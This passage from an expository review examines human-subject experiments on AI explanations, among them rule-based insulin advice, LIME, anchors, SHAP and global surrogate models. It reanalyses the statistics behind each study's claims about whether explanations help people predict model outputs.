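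The prediction test was also less sensitive than the factor test because it had only two possible answers. Someone who predicts correctly whenever they know the decisive factor, and otherwise guesses, will get 85% of predictions right if they know the factor in 70% of cases (0.7 + 0.3 × 0.5). If an explanation raises their knowledge of the factor to 90% of cases, they will get 95% right. A 20-point gain on the factor test therefore becomes a 10-point gain on the prediction test, which is about the smallest the experiment could reliably detect.

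Real participants were less consistent than this. The correlation between naming factors and predicting advice was .134 in the control group, −.179 in the example group, and .487 in the rule group (p = .066). Rules may have helped people connect the factor with the advice, but 15 people are too few to tell.

The experiment found that neither style detectably improved participants' predictions over seeing the advice alone. These results don't support the paper's stronger conclusion that neither style "enabled participants to correctly predict the system's advice in novel situations". The control group had watched the adviser handle 18 cases, and people can learn a good deal from that, so all three groups may have predicted the adviser well.

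### Following the advice in Experiment II

Experiment II tested whether explanations help people tell good advice from bad. The rules of Experiment I still determined the correct dose, but the adviser now made mistakes because it used the thresholds in the last column of the table above. On a 28 °C day, for example, the correct dose was higher than usual because the temperature was above 26 °C, but the adviser didn't take the heat into account until the temperature passed 31 °C.

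The adviser's errors therefore came from three narrow ranges of exercise, temperature and tension. A participant who noticed these ranges could have corrected the adviser every time. To make that possible, the researchers told participants after each learning trial whether their decision had been correct. The advice was right in 12 of the 18 learning trials.

In each of the 30 test trials, participants saw the situation and the advice, plus the explanation in two of the groups, and then chose a dose. The researchers counted how often participants followed the advice and how often they chose the correct dose.

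Both kinds of explanation made people follow the advice more often than the control group did (p < .001 for examples, p = .049 for rules). The two styles did not differ significantly (p = .068), so the results gave little support to the prediction that examples would be far more persuasive.

The result for rules is fragile. The researchers excluded one member of the rule group, who had followed the advice only a third of the time, and they report that the exclusion changed the outcome. Including that person would lower the group's average and widen its spread, and either change would push the p-value from .049 past the .05 threshold. The result for examples is not so close to the threshold.

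Decisions did not improve significantly (p = .192), although both explanation groups did slightly better than the control group and the example group did best. This pattern could arise without anyone getting better at spotting mistakes. The adviser was right two-thirds of the time, so a person who follows it in a share q of cases, chosen at random, will be right in

q × 2/3 + (1 − q) × 1/3 = (1 + q)/3

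of them. If q rises from 70% to 85%, accuracy rises from about 57% to 62%. The person has simply become more obedient to an adviser that is right more often than not.

The researchers conclude that explanations made people follow advice "even when incorrect". Their measure counted all followed advice, right or wrong, and they report no separate figure for the wrong advice. Some of the extra agreement was probably with wrong advice, since accuracy rose so little, but the published analysis does not test this directly.

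Participants' confidence predicted their performance no better here than in Experiment I. How well they thought they could tell when the adviser was right had a correlation of only .146 with their correct decisions. Their average estimate of the adviser's accuracy was 74.8%, but its actual accuracy was 66.7%. In Experiment I, where the adviser never made a mistake and nobody received feedback, the average estimate was almost the same, at 75.2%. Participants seem to have started both experiments with a general idea of how reliable such a system would be, and they did not change it much when a third of the advice was wrong.

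The researchers used different participants in the two experiments so that practice in one task would not affect the other. The study therefore can't show whether people who understood the adviser better were also better at rejecting its mistakes.

### A test of rules without a fitted surrogate

The researchers wrote both the rules that ran the adviser and the explanations, which they revised several times with advice from specialists in explanation and interaction design. They did not fit a surrogate to the adviser, so fidelity was not at issue, and the study tests the form of an explanation.

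In several respects, the explanations in this experiment were easier to learn from than a real surrogate's could be. Each explanation mentioned only the factor that mattered, whereas LIME may list several weights of similar size. Unlike the weights of a local surrogate, the thresholds were the same in every case, so a participant who learned that the adviser reacts to fewer than six hours of sleep could apply this to any night. Six explanations of single cases were enough to describe the whole system if each concerned a different factor.

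The participants may not have known that. An explanation of one case doesn't state that the same threshold applies to the next. To illustrate the rule style, the researchers give an explanation in which the adviser recommends a lower dose because the temperature is below 10 degrees, and would have recommended a normal one above 30. Someone who reads this knows nothing about what happens at 20 degrees. (The illustration is separate from the rules in the table.)

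The prediction result isn't firm, but if people really can't predict such a simple system from accurate rules, they have little hope of predicting a random forest from approximate ones, where the surrogate's errors are added to their own. The finding on naming factors is much more secure. It shows that people learn from rules which factor the system relied on, without being asked to study them. With a fitted surrogate, the benefit would depend on whether its rules included the right factor, since people would presumably learn a wrong one just as readily.

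### Why the rules may not have helped prediction

Van der Waa and colleagues think the main problem was the lack of a causal rationale. Their rules gave the temperature at which the advice changed, but not why temperature should affect an insulin dose. In conversations after the experiment, most participants who had seen explanations said they were hard to apply to new situations, and several wanted to know the reason behind a rule.

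These comments are suggestive, but the experiment did not test the diagnosis, because no group received reasons as well as rules. Reasons also may not have been necessary. The adviser consisted of its six rules, and a person could predict it perfectly by applying them. The only reasons to give were facts about the human body, which might have made the rules seem less arbitrary. Those facts could have made a rule easier to remember, or helped someone guess the direction of a rule they had forgotten, but they would not have shown whether the threshold for exercise was 17 minutes or 20.

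The researchers also suggest that the task was too intuitive. The control group named the decisive factor in nearly 70% of the test trials, compared with 33% for guessing. They may have learned some of the answers by watching the adviser during the learning trials and reached others through common sense. If common sense already gave people most of the answers, the explanations had less to add.

This could explain why rules improved one measure and not the other. People can work out from common sense that heavy drinking calls for caution, and in many cases that would be enough to predict the advice. A rule that names the relevant factor helps them see that the adviser ignores water and caffeine, which they couldn't work out from common sense. They also couldn't find an exact threshold that way, so rules should help most in cases close to one. The researchers had expected people to learn the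 thresholds but report no separate results for cases near them.

Another possibility is that the learning phase was too short. If the 18 learning trials were spread evenly over the six factors that mattered, each rule was decisive only three times. The researchers accept that people may need longer to work out a boundary from examples, and that 18 trials may not have been enough. They believe a longer phase would have made the effects stronger. That may well be true of prediction, but the control group would also have had more chances to learn from the advice. The researchers also note that participants could have kept learning during the 30 test trials. Participants had no feedback at that stage, so they could only have learned by comparing cases.

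Presentation may also explain some of the advantage of rules over examples in naming the factor. Several people in the explanation groups did not understand why the screen highlighted one of the factors, and people in the example group complained that the information was not concise or well arranged. Two past days with three values each also take more reading than one rule.

Further experiments could distinguish between these possible causes. If the problem was that the rules gave no reasons, adding a sentence of medical background to each rule should improve participants' predictions. If participants had too little practice, doubling the learning trials should improve them. If the task was too easy, an improvement should appear when the rules contradict common sense or the test cases lie close to the thresholds. If the groups were too small, repeating the same experiment with more people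 might be enough to show an improvement.

### An earlier result in favour of rules

*Why and why not explanations improve the intelligibility of context-aware intelligent systems* (Lim, Dey and Avrahami, 2009) reports a more encouraging result for a system that followed rules. Explanations of why the system acted as it did improved people's understanding of it, and they worked better than explanations of why it did not do something else.

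The rules in the insulin study explained both why and why not. In the made-up trial above, "the patient slept fewer than six hours" answers why, and "after a longer night, the advice would have been a lower dose" answers why not. If the findings of Lim and colleagues carry over, the second part, the contrast that van der Waa and colleagues added, may have been less useful. That would be surprising, because people need to know where the boundary is to predict new cases, and the contrast gives its position. One possible reason is that users must imagine a different case right after reading what the system did, and may confuse the two. Neither study settles this, since the insulin experiment did not include rules without a contrast.

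The two results are compatible unless the benefit found elsewhere was very large, because a non-significant difference between groups of 15 doesn't rule out a smaller one. The insulin study also found that rules improved one part of understanding. Both studies found that people can learn something from the rules that actually govern a system, but neither tested rules that only approximate a model.

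### Later uses of the study

The researchers planned to combine rules and examples in an interactive explanation, develop methods that generate causal explanations, and repeat such studies with diabetes patients. Van der Waa's doctoral thesis, *Explainable artificial intelligence for human AI collaboration* (2022), continues this research by developing and evaluating a core set of explanations that support people who work with AI systems.

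At least one later article on decision support inaccurately lists this study among those in which explanations improved people's performance. The improvement in Experiment II was small and not significant. It would also be inaccurate to cite Experiment I as proof that rules don't help people predict a system.

No direct replication seems to have appeared, nor a correction of the repeated F value. A replication would be easier to run than most in this field, because the adviser is only a list of six rules. It would need about 50 people in each group to have a good chance of detecting a moderate effect. It should also include pairs of test cases, such as 25 °C and 27 °C, that people using common sense would treat alike but the adviser treats differently.

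## Experiments with explanations of single cases

The rules in the insulin study described the adviser exactly, whereas LIME's weights and anchors only approximate a black-box model locally. Researchers have tested these approximations with people since 2016, but the first experiments did not ask participants to predict a model's output.

### Spotting a bad classifier with LIME

When Ribeiro and colleagues introduced LIME in 2016, they tested whether explanations reveal that a model is untrustworthy. They trained two versions of a classifier that sorts newsgroup posts into "Christianity" and "atheism". The first relied partly on accidental patterns in the data, such as the word "Posting" in message headers, which appeared almost only in the atheism posts. The researchers removed many such features by hand before training the second.

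| | Posts from the same newsgroups | Web pages on the same topics |
|---|---|---|
| Original classifier | 94.0% | 57.3% |
| Cleaned classifier | 88.6% | 69.0% |

Online workers with no expertise in machine learning saw explanations from both classifiers side by side for six documents, with up to six words in each explanation. They chose the classifier they thought would do better in the real world. Each version of the experiment had 100 workers. The workers were good at picking the cleaned classifier, and did better with LIME than with a simpler method that removes influential words one by one. They also did better when software chose a varied set of documents than when it chose documents at random.

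This result is useful, but it does not test transfer. A worker only has to notice that "Posting" has nothing to do with atheism, which takes some knowledge of religion but no ability to predict how either classifier would label a new post. The same applies to a follow-up in which workers improved the original classifier, in about 11 minutes over three rounds, by marking irrelevant words for deletion.

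In another experiment, the researchers deliberately trained a bad image classifier on 20 photographs, in which every wolf stood on snow and no husky did. They showed 27 graduate students ten of its predictions, including a husky on snow it labelled a wolf and a wolf without snow it labelled a husky. The students then saw the same ten photographs with LIME explanations, which highlighted the parts of the image that counted towards the label.

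| | Before explanations | After explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted the classifier | 10 of 27 | 3 of 27 |
| Mentioned snow or background | 12 of 27 | 25 of 27 |

This experiment comes closer to testing transfer because the classifier in effect followed a single rule. On 60 further photographs, it answered "wolf" whenever there was snow or a light background at the bottom. A student who knew this could have predicted the classifier's answer on any new photograph, but the researchers asked for the rule and never for a prediction. The explanations also highlighted the snow, so students could read the answer off them. No group looked at the photographs twice without explanations, so some students may have noticed the snow just because they had a second look.

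### Anchors against LIME on unseen cases

Ribeiro and colleagues asked 26 students to predict models' outputs in their 2018 paper on anchors. The students had taken or were taking a machine-learning course. Each student looked through ten of a model's outputs and predicted its output on ten random new cases. The student then saw one explanation and predicted ten cases, then saw a second explanation and predicted ten more. One model predicted whether people earn over $50,000, and the other whether released prisoners would be arrested again. Students who saw LIME explanations for one model saw anchors for the other.

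The students also predicted the answers of a system that answers questions about images. For each of two images, they made predictions for 20 questions before seeing an explanation and 20 after. Throughout, the researchers told students to predict only if they were very confident and otherwise to choose "I don't know". In the table below, the first figure is precision, the percentage of the students' predictions that were correct. The figure in brackets is the percentage of cases for which they made a prediction.

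| | Income | Re-arrest | Image 1 | Image 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 54.8 (79.6) | 83.1 (63.5) | 61.5 (39.8) | 68.4 (30.8) |
| One LIME explanation | 68.3 (89.2) | 98.1 (55.4) | 57.5 (71.5) | 76.3 (54.2) |
| One anchor | 100.0 (43.1) | 97.8 (24.6) | 93.0 (31.9) | 98.9 (27.3) |
| Two LIME explanations | 89.9 (78.5) | 72.9 (63.1) | – | – |
| Two anchors | 87.4 (62.3) | 95.8 (45.4) | – | – |

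Students were also faster with anchors in every comparison. On the income model, they took 13.0 seconds per prediction with one anchor and 28.5 seconds with one LIME explanation. Many students said that applying a rule was easier than combining weights, and 21 of the 26 preferred anchors.

The precision figures make anchors look better than they are, because students could skip the cases that a narrow rule did not cover. For example, a rule that lists every feature value of the explained case always qualifies as an anchor, but someone using it would avoid errors only by skipping almost every other case.

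A rough correction is to count the skipped cases as guesses with 50% accuracy. With one LIME explanation of the income model, for instance, this gives 0.683 × 0.892 + 0.5 × 0.108, or about 66%.

| | No explanation | One LIME | One anchor | Two LIME | Two anchors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 54% | 66% | 72% | 81% | 73% |
| Re-arrest | 71% | 77% | 62% | 64% | 71% |

Neither method is better on this measure. For the re-arrest model, students scored the same after seeing two anchors as they did before seeing any explanation. The calculation is approximate, and students might have guessed better than chance on the cases they skipped.

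Ribeiro and colleagues reasonably defend letting people skip questions, arguing that people hardly understand a model if they keep thinking they know what it will do and are often wrong. On the first image, one LIME explanation raised the share of questions students answered from 39.8% to 71.5%, while precision fell slightly. Students became more willing to answer but no more accurate, which a test that required every answer would not have shown.

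Whether LIME or anchors are better depends on how much harm a wrong prediction does. With one explanation of the income model, LIME users were right on about 61% of all cases and wrong on 28%, while anchor users were right on 43% and never wrong. Anchors are therefore better for this model if a wrong prediction does more than about two-thirds as much harm as a right one does good. For the re-arrest model, LIME users made almost no mistakes after one explanation and answered more than twice as many cases as anchor users, so LIME was better almost however harmful a mistake is.

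These comparisons involve few answers. The percentages in brackets are consistent with 13 students per explanation type, so the 97.8% precision for one anchor on the re-arrest model would come from about 32 answers. After the second explanation, LIME's precision rose by 22 points on one model and fell by 25 on the other, which suggests that chance, or the choice of which cases to explain, strongly affected the results. The paper doesn't state whether students could still see the explanations while making predictions, so we don't know how much they had to remember.

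### Five methods with a baseline

Hase and Bansal designed the four controls in their 2020 experiment to remove several of these problems. Thirty-two undergraduates with some training in computer science or statistics took 39 tests in person. They gave 2,166 responses, 1,103 in the forward test and 1,063 in the counterfactual test with edited cases. Ten of the students took a second test with a different data set and method.

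The students saw one of five kinds of explanation:

- LIME, with five weights, their sum, the baseline and the predicted output
- anchors
- a decision-boundary method, which edits the case step by step until the model's label changes
- a prototype method, which shows the most similar typical case and the features that made it similar
- a composite of the other four

Only LIME and anchors are surrogates. The prototype method replaces the network's last layer, so it explains a slightly different model than the other methods do.

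The researchers reported the change in accuracy after explanations separately by type of data and by type of test. The table gives the change in percentage points, with p-values in brackets.

| | Text | Tabular | Forward test | Counterfactual test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | +0.99 (.834) | +11.25 (.014) | +5.70 (.197) | +5.25 (.309) |
| Anchors | +1.71 (.704) | +5.01 (.234) | +0.86 (.869) | +5.66 (.140) |
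| Prototype | +3.68 (.421) | +1.68 (.711) | −2.64 (.566) | +9.53 (.032) |
| Decision boundary | −1.93 (.756) | +5.27 (.271) | −0.92 (.876) | +2.48 (.667) |
| Composite | +3.80 (.486) | +0.33 (.952) | −2.07 (.618) | +7.36 (.122) |

The left and right halves of the table divide up the same responses, so they are not separate evidence. The well-known result is LIME's gain of 11.25 points on tabular data, which pools the forward and counterfactual tests. In the counterfactual test, the explanation of the original case was still on screen, so only the forward test measures transfer. LIME's gain in the forward test was 5.70 points across text and tabular data combined, and the paper doesn't report it for tabular data alone. LIME may well have helped people predict new tabular cases, but the published numbers don't establish it.

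### Ten comparisons and wide intervals

A p-value of .014 would be fairly strong evidence if the researchers had made a single comparison. They made ten by type of data. If none of the explanations had any effect and the comparisons were independent, the chance of at least one p-value below .05 would be

1 − 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 40%.

The Bonferroni correction multiplies each p-value by the number of comparisons, here ten. LIME's .014 becomes .14, and the prototype method's .032 in the comparison by type of test becomes .32, so neither is significant. Correcting for ten comparisons is strict if only the two surrogates are of interest, but even with four (two surrogates on two types of data), LIME's corrected p-value is .056.

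That doesn't mean that the explanations had no effect. The 95% confidence intervals, which show the range of true effects that fit the data reasonably well, are very wide:

| | Estimated change | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| LIME, tabular | +11.25 | +2.4 to +20.1 |
| LIME, text | +0.99 | −8.6 to +10.6 |
| Anchors, tabular | +5.01 | −3.6 to +13.6 |
| Anchors, text | +1.71 | −7.7 to +11.1 |
| LIME, forward test | +5.70 | −3.4 to +14.8 |
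| Prototype, counterfactual test | +9.53 | +1.0 to +18.1 |

The intervals are this wide in large part because the experiment averaged fewer than four tests per combination of method and data. It had an 80% chance of detecting a gain of about 12 or 13 points. It would usually have missed a gain of 5 points, and only a large estimated gain could reach significance. If LIME's true benefit on tabular data is 5 points, an estimate of 11 is a typical overstatement for a significant result from an experiment this small.

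The differences between methods and between data types are even less certain. LIME beat anchors on tabular data by about 6 points, but the margin of error on that difference is about 12 points if the errors in the two estimates are independent. LIME did 10 points better on tabular data than on text, with a margin of error of about 13 points.

Weights might transfer better on tabular data because every case has the same features. Every person in the income data has an age and a marital status, so a user can apply a weight learned from one case to the next, while a word from one film review may never appear in another. But a larger experiment would first have to confirm that weights do transfer better on tabular data.

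Hase and Bansal interpret both the intervals and the ratings cautiously. Students rated from 1 to 7 how well each explanation showed why the model gave its output. In the counterfactual test, a rating of 5 instead of 4 was associated with a change in accuracy of between −2.9 and +5.2 points on text, and between −2.6 and +5.3 on tabular data. Ratings therefore did not detectably predict success, but the data can't exclude an increase of 5 points per rating step, which would be substantial. Comparisons between methods also gave mixed results. LIME on tabular data had the highest average rating (5.36) and the largest gain, while the composite method had the second-highest rating on tabular data (5.10) but almost no gain there.

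### When an anchor's word disappears

The "bittersweet" review from the counterfactual test shows how an accurate anchor can fail to help. The model labelled the original review as positive, and the edit replaced "bittersweet" and two other words.

The anchor was "if 'bittersweet' appears, then positive". Its precision concerns only variants of the review that contain the word:

P(positive | "bittersweet" appears) ≥ 0.95.

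The edited review doesn't contain "bittersweet", so the student needs a different probability, P(positive | "bittersweet" does not appear), which the anchor doesn't constrain. The student would see the same anchor whether 94% of the variants without the word were positive, in which case the label would probably stay the same, or only 10% were, in which case it would probably change.

Someone who misreads the rule as "only if 'bittersweet' appears" will answer "negative" for the edited review, which happened to be correct. The same misreading would give the wrong answer whenever the other words are enough to keep a review positive. The anchor is a sufficient condition for the label, but the question about the edited review depends on whether the word was necessary.

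LIME did worse than the anchor here because it implied the wrong answer. Its baseline was 0.91, and it listed five words, each with an absolute weight below 0.04. The edit removed three of them. The other two can change the score by less than 0.08 in total, so LIME's score for the edited review stays above 0.83, which is clearly positive, but the model classified the review as negative. After seeing explanations, students answered correctly in only 7 of 13 responses, and no method improved on its first-round accuracy.

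Users did better on another review. "Pretty much sucks, but has a funny moment or two" was changed to "Mostly just bothers, but looks a funny moment or two", and the model's label stayed positive. LIME gave positive weights to "funny" and "moment", which the edit kept, and a negative weight of 0.23 to "sucks", which it removed, so a user could work out that the score would not fall. Among users of LIME and prototypes, correct answers rose from three of six to five of six. Weights can therefore help with an edited case when they include the words that matter, but users can't tell from the list whether it includes them.

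### Software agents that received the explanations

*Use-Case-Grounded Simulations for Explanation Evaluation* uses small neural networks, called agents, as its software predictors. Its method, SimEvals, uses the agents to choose which explanations are worth testing on people. If an agent predicts the black-box model well, the explanations it was given contain information that a person might be able to use. One of the paper's tests recreated Hase and Bansal's experiment on the income data.

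| Training cases | LIME, full display | LIME, weights only | Anchors | No explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 94.2% | 86.3% | 89.2% | 82.3% |
| 32 | 99.8% | 90.8% | 93.5% | 83.7% |
| 100 | 100% | 91.8% | 94.7% | 85.7% |
| 1,000 | 100% | 96.3% | 93.7% | 88.7% |

With the full display, the agents did best with LIME, second best with anchors and worst with no explanation. The researchers compare this ranking with human accuracies of 81.9%, 75.8% and 70.7%, and conclude that the agents reproduced the human result.

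Unlike Hase and Bansal's students in the forward test, the agents received an explanation for every test case. With LIME's full display, they could reach 100% by copying the surrogate's predicted output. A score reached this way measures the surrogate's fidelity on the explained case rather than transfer to new cases.

In the column for weights alone, which leaves out the predicted output and the sums, LIME fell below anchors at 16, 32 and 100 training cases and was ahead only at 1,000. The gaps at the smaller sizes are about 3 points and within the range of error, so neither method was clearly better. Hase and Bansal's students had 16 cases to learn from, the number at which the agents with weights alone did worst.

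The researchers label the human column forward simulation, but its figures are the tabular results that pool both tests (70.7 + 11.25 is about 82). The agents therefore matched an ordering that the human data doesn't firmly establish, on a different task from the one that produced it. SimEvals can still help rule out explanations. If an agent can't predict the model even when given the explanation of the test case, people are unlikely to do better from memory.

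*ConSim* follows the human forward test more closely, because its simulator receives explanations of individual cases before the test. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) still follows the older practice of supplying explanations for the unseen test cases. It trains a separate agent for each type of explanation and subtracts the accuracy of an agent without explanations from that agent's accuracy.

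### Reading the direction of a weight

LIME clearly helped in another experiment by the SimEvals researchers, which split 80 online workers into groups of 20 that saw different explanations or none. Workers saw a piece of furniture's height, length and predicted price, and had to say whether making it longer would raise the predicted price. They practised on 15 items with feedback and then answered 15 more without it, with any explanations on screen throughout. LIME users were right 69.4% of the time, SHAP users 41.4%, and workers without an explanation 48.6%. LIME's advantage over each alternative was significant (p < .01).

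SHAP and LIME measure different things. Suppose the price falls with the square of the distance from an ideal length, and lengths are spread evenly up to 5 units either side of the ideal. An item 1 unit too long has a penalty of 1, while the average penalty is 25/3, or about 8.3. SHAP compares the item with the average, so it gives length a value of about +7.3. A LIME surrogate fitted closely around the item gives length a negative weight, because making the item longer would lower its price (the slope there is −2).

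A LIME user therefore only had to check whether the weight for length was positive or negative. Many, but not all, workers learned to do this. The researchers used a different price model for every item, so workers could not apply what they had learned about one model to the next. This is good evidence that people can use a local weight to predict the effect of a small change to the explained case, but not evidence about other cases, where the slope may be different.

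In a third task, workers had to detect whether someone had filled in missing ages with an average value before training a model. They saw plots that combined explanations of 1,000 cases. SHAP users were right 67.4% of the time and LIME users 48.0%, so the best explanation depended on the task.

### Later tests with people

*An Evaluation of Explanation Methods for Black-Box Detectors of Machine-Generated Text* (2024) appears to be the most recent test of all three local methods. Participants predicted whether a detector would label a text as written by a person or a machine, before and after seeing explanations. They did slightly better after seeing SHAP or anchors explanations, but the gains were not significant. With LIME, they did 13.12% worse (p = .006).

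This result remains significant after correction for three methods (.006 × 3 = .018). However, the statistical test treats paired answers as independent. If the researchers pooled several answers from each participant, the true p-value would probably be higher. The drop is also larger than any in Hase and Bansal's interval for LIME on text, so this task or its explanations may have made LIME particularly misleading. This result is not enough to conclude that LIME generally harms people's predictions of text models.

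The same participants rated LIME as the most useful of the three methods. They tended to agree that its explanations would help them do better in the second round, but they did worse. Participants with SHAP, whose accuracy improved the most, tended to disagree. In the 2018 anchors study, 24 of 26 students said that they would be more precise with anchors, and anchors did have higher precision in most comparisons. So people's opinions of an explanation are sometimes right, but a researcher has to run the prediction test to find out when.

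Researchers seem not to have published any forward-simulation study of LIME, SHAP or anchors with people in 2025 or 2026. They have continued to test other kinds of explanation this way, including the heat maps of Baer and colleagues and the self-explanations in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*. *Enhancing the Comprehensibility of Text Explanations via Unsupervised Concept Discovery* (2025) had people predict a text model's output from the concepts it relied on, with the explanation on screen. The most careful estimate of what people learn from LIME's weights or from anchors therefore still comes from 39 tests in 2020.

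## Experiments with surrogates of the whole model

With a global surrogate, a user can apply the same description to every new case. Someone who studies 16 cases with a single decision tree practises the same set of rules each time, whereas with LIME they see 16 different lists of weights and have to work out which of them, if any, suits a new case.

Global surrogates might therefore transfer better than local ones. But a global surrogate has to describe everything the model does, so one that is short enough to remember will be wrong in places.

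### How long an accurate description has to be

Di Castro and Bertini (2019), in *Surrogate Decision Tree Visualization*, measured this trade-off on credit-risk data. They trained decision trees to imitate several classifiers and varied the trees' maximum depth.

| Black-box model | Nodes in a smaller tree | Fidelity | Nodes in a larger tree | Fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest neighbours | 111 | 94.0% | 353 | 100% |
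| Linear discriminant analysis | 113 | 95.4% | 271 | 100% |
| Neural network | 101 | 94.2% | 325 | 100% |

Each node is either a test or a final label, so a tree of 111 nodes has 56 final labels, and therefore 56 rules, if every test has two outcomes. That is too many to expect anyone to memorise, and gaining the last 6% of fidelity would triple the number. The paper mentions no separate test cases, so fidelity on new applicants may be lower.

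Lakkaraju, Caruana and colleagues (2017), in *Interpretable & Explorable Approximations of Black Box Models*, tried to get more fidelity out of fewer words. Their surrogate has two levels of rules. An outer condition picks out a group, such as patients who smoke and don't exercise, and inner rules give the model's label within that group. Their program, BETA, looks for the set of rules R that does best on a weighted sum,

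maximise λ₁f₁(R) + λ₂f₂(R) + … + λ₅f₅(R),

with caps on the number of rules, their length and the number of groups. The five terms reward few conditions, different features in the outer and inner rules, few cases that satisfy two rules at once, wide coverage, and few disagreements with the black-box model.

One rule-based surrogate approximated a five-layer neural network that predicted depression from the health records of about 33,000 people. With an average of 10 conditions per rule, the surrogate gave the same prediction as the network in about 85% of cases. Other rule-based methods needed at least 20 conditions per rule to do as well.

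### Answering questions with the surrogate on screen

Lakkaraju and colleagues then asked 33 people online to answer five questions about the network's behaviour using rules shown on the screen. One question asked whether the network was certain to label a 65-year-old woman healthy and, if not, what else would have to be true of her. Participants saw rules from BETA or from one of two older methods, one that produces decision sets and one that produces decision lists. A decision set is a group of unordered if-then rules, while each rule in a decision list applies only if all the earlier ones did not apply.

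| Rules on screen | Correct answers | Seconds per question |
|---|---|---|
| BETA | 94.5% | 160.1 |
| Decision set | 89.2% | 231.1 |
| Decision list | 83.7% | 368.5 |
| BETA, tailored to the question | 98.3% | 78.3 |

If the 33 people were split evenly between the groups, 94.5% is about 52 correct answers out of 55, and 83.7% is about 46. Chance could produce a gap of six answers, so the accuracy differences are weak evidence. The time differences are more striking, especially for the decision list, where readers must check every earlier rule before using a later one.

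The last row comes from another 11 people. For each question, the researchers showed them a version of the rules whose outer conditions used the features in that question. This halved the time, but it also pointed people to the relevant part of the rules, which users would otherwise have to find themselves.

In 2019, the researchers planned to ask people the same kind of question with LIME explanations. After early discussions with a few test subjects, they judged the questions almost impossible to answer with LIME, because it doesn't define the region where each explanation applies. Instead of testing people with LIME, they asked 12 people which explanations they would rather use for such questions, and all 12 chose the two-level rules.

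Bastani and colleagues ran a similar study with 46 graduate students who had a background in machine learning. Each student answered ten questions about the forest that predicts diabetes risk, five with a 31-node tree on screen and five with a decision list of eight rules and a default. Students had to say, for instance, whether otherwise healthy patients over 50 were at high risk, or which patients a stop-smoking programme should target. They could skip a question if they had no answer after a minute or two.

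The students did better with the tree (p = .02), although it was much larger than the list. For one question about the list, they had to say what else they would need to know to determine the risk of patients aged 41 to 52 who take arthritis medication. The first rule covers people under 41, the second covers people on a strong painkiller, and the third labels everyone else on arthritis medication as low risk. So they needed to know only whether the patients take the painkiller. 65% of students got this right, while 91% correctly answered the corresponding question about the tree.

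Part of that gap may come from the questions, because the researchers had to rewrite each one to fit the surrogate, so the tree question described different patients and offered different answers. In a second task, students answered three questions about a controller that balances a pole on a moving cart. They again did at least as well with a tree as with rules, but the difference was not significant.

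### Reading a surrogate and predicting the model

Both studies scored answers against the surrogate. Bastani and colleagues told students to ignore what they knew about diabetes and answer only from the structure of the model they were shown. A score of 94.5% therefore measures how well people read the rules, and their accuracy in predicting the network would be lower.

A rough calculation shows how much lower. If people's reading errors are unrelated to the surrogate's own errors, the earlier formula for a user who knows some of the true labels applies here too. With r for the share of cases in which the user applies the surrogate correctly, and φ for the surrogate's fidelity, it becomes

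score = r·φ + (1 − r)·(1 − φ).

If r is 94.5% and φ is 85%, the user would predict the network correctly in about 81% of cases. If r is 83.7%, as for the decision list, the figure is 74%. Perfect reading (r = 100%) would raise it only to 85%. These estimates are for people who can still see the rules.

Bastani and colleagues checked whether the right answers about each surrogate were also true of the black-box model. For the forest, the tree's answers were true on all four questions that they could check, and the list's answers were true on three of four. For the cart, both surrogates' answers were all true of the model. But most of these questions were about groups. "High risk" counts as the true answer for a group if the forest gives that label to most of its members, so a surrogate can pass this check and still be wrong about many individual patients.

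The tree also showed that, contrary to common sense, a diagnosis such as a fungal nail infection moved patients over 50 with high cholesterol into the low-risk group. A physician suggested that these patients had recently seen a doctor, who might have advised them on how to avoid diabetes. The records supported this, since patients in this group with no earlier visits were at higher risk than those who had made one. Someone who learned the pattern could predict the forest's output in cases where medical knowledge would mislead them. The study didn't test whether anyone could do so without the tree.

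### Learning a detector of fake hotel reviews

In *Explain, Edit, and Understand* (2021), Arora, Pruthi and colleagues removed the explanations before the test. Their participants learned about models that classify hotel reviews as genuine or fake. People classify such reviews correctly only about 60% of the time, so they bring few useful expectations to the task.

One model was a logistic regression, which adds up a weight for each word in the review and was right on 87.8% of reviews. One group of participants saw these weights, which describe the model exactly, and another saw no explanation. The other model was BERT, a neural language model that the researchers had trained further on the reviews, and it was right on 89.8%. Five groups worked with BERT:

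- no explanation
- LIME
- integrated gradients, a method that scores words by how strongly the output responds to them and is not a surrogate
- the weights of a linear "student" that imitates BERT
- the student's weights, plus a list of its 20 strongest words for each label

The student is a global surrogate. To fit it, the researchers downloaded 13,700 more hotel reviews, had BERT label them, and trained a linear model on those labels. It matched BERT on 88.2% of the downloaded reviews. LIME and the student both give each word a weight, which appeared as highlights in the text. LIME calculates new weights for every review, whereas the student gives a word the same weight in every review.

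The 173 participants were online workers, with 25 in every group but one, which had 23. Each spent about 90 minutes on 20 training reviews and 10 test reviews. One test review followed every two training reviews, so that participants had less time to forget. For each review, they guessed the model's label, learned the answer, and then had three minutes to edit the text to lower the model's confidence in that label.

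The edits had to leave the guest's experience of the hotel unchanged. For example, workers could change "My husband and I" to "We", but they could not invent a complaint about rude staff. The researchers threw out submissions that rewrote most of a review and checked the rest by hand. During training, workers saw highlights that changed as they typed. In the test, they saw no highlights or word list but could still see how each edit changed the model's confidence.

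| Model and explanation | Correct guesses | Labels flipped in training | Labels flipped in test | Drop in confidence in test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression, none | 53.1% | 8.2% | 15.0% | 5.9 |
| Logistic regression, weights | 54.5% | 36.7% | 16.0% | 8.9 |
| BERT, none | 57.1% | 15.0% | 12.4% | 9.2 |
| BERT, LIME | 56.4% | 14.4% | 7.7% | 6.1 |
| BERT, integrated gradients | 56.6% | 23.6% | 13.6% | 10.4 |
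| BERT, student's weights | 60.5% | 32.2% | 21.3% | 14.9 |
| BERT, student's weights and word list | 55.7% | 40.6% | 31.6% | 23.6 |

No explanation significantly improved people's guesses, which were only a little better than chance in every group. The logistic regression result is the most informative because the weights describe that model exactly. After adjusting for differences between batches of test reviews, the researchers estimate that seeing the weights raised accuracy by 2.3 points (95% interval −2.1 to +6.7). As with the exact rules for insulin doses, an accurate description of a simple model did not detectably help people predict it.

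The weights of the logistic regression were very useful for editing while people could see them, but most of the advantage disappeared afterwards. In the test, workers who had seen the weights reduced the model's confidence by 2.9 points more than the control group did. Arora and colleagues call this difference significant at the .05 level in their text, but their table marks it only as p < .1, and the interval (−0.2 to +6.0) includes zero.

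### The local and the global surrogate of BERT

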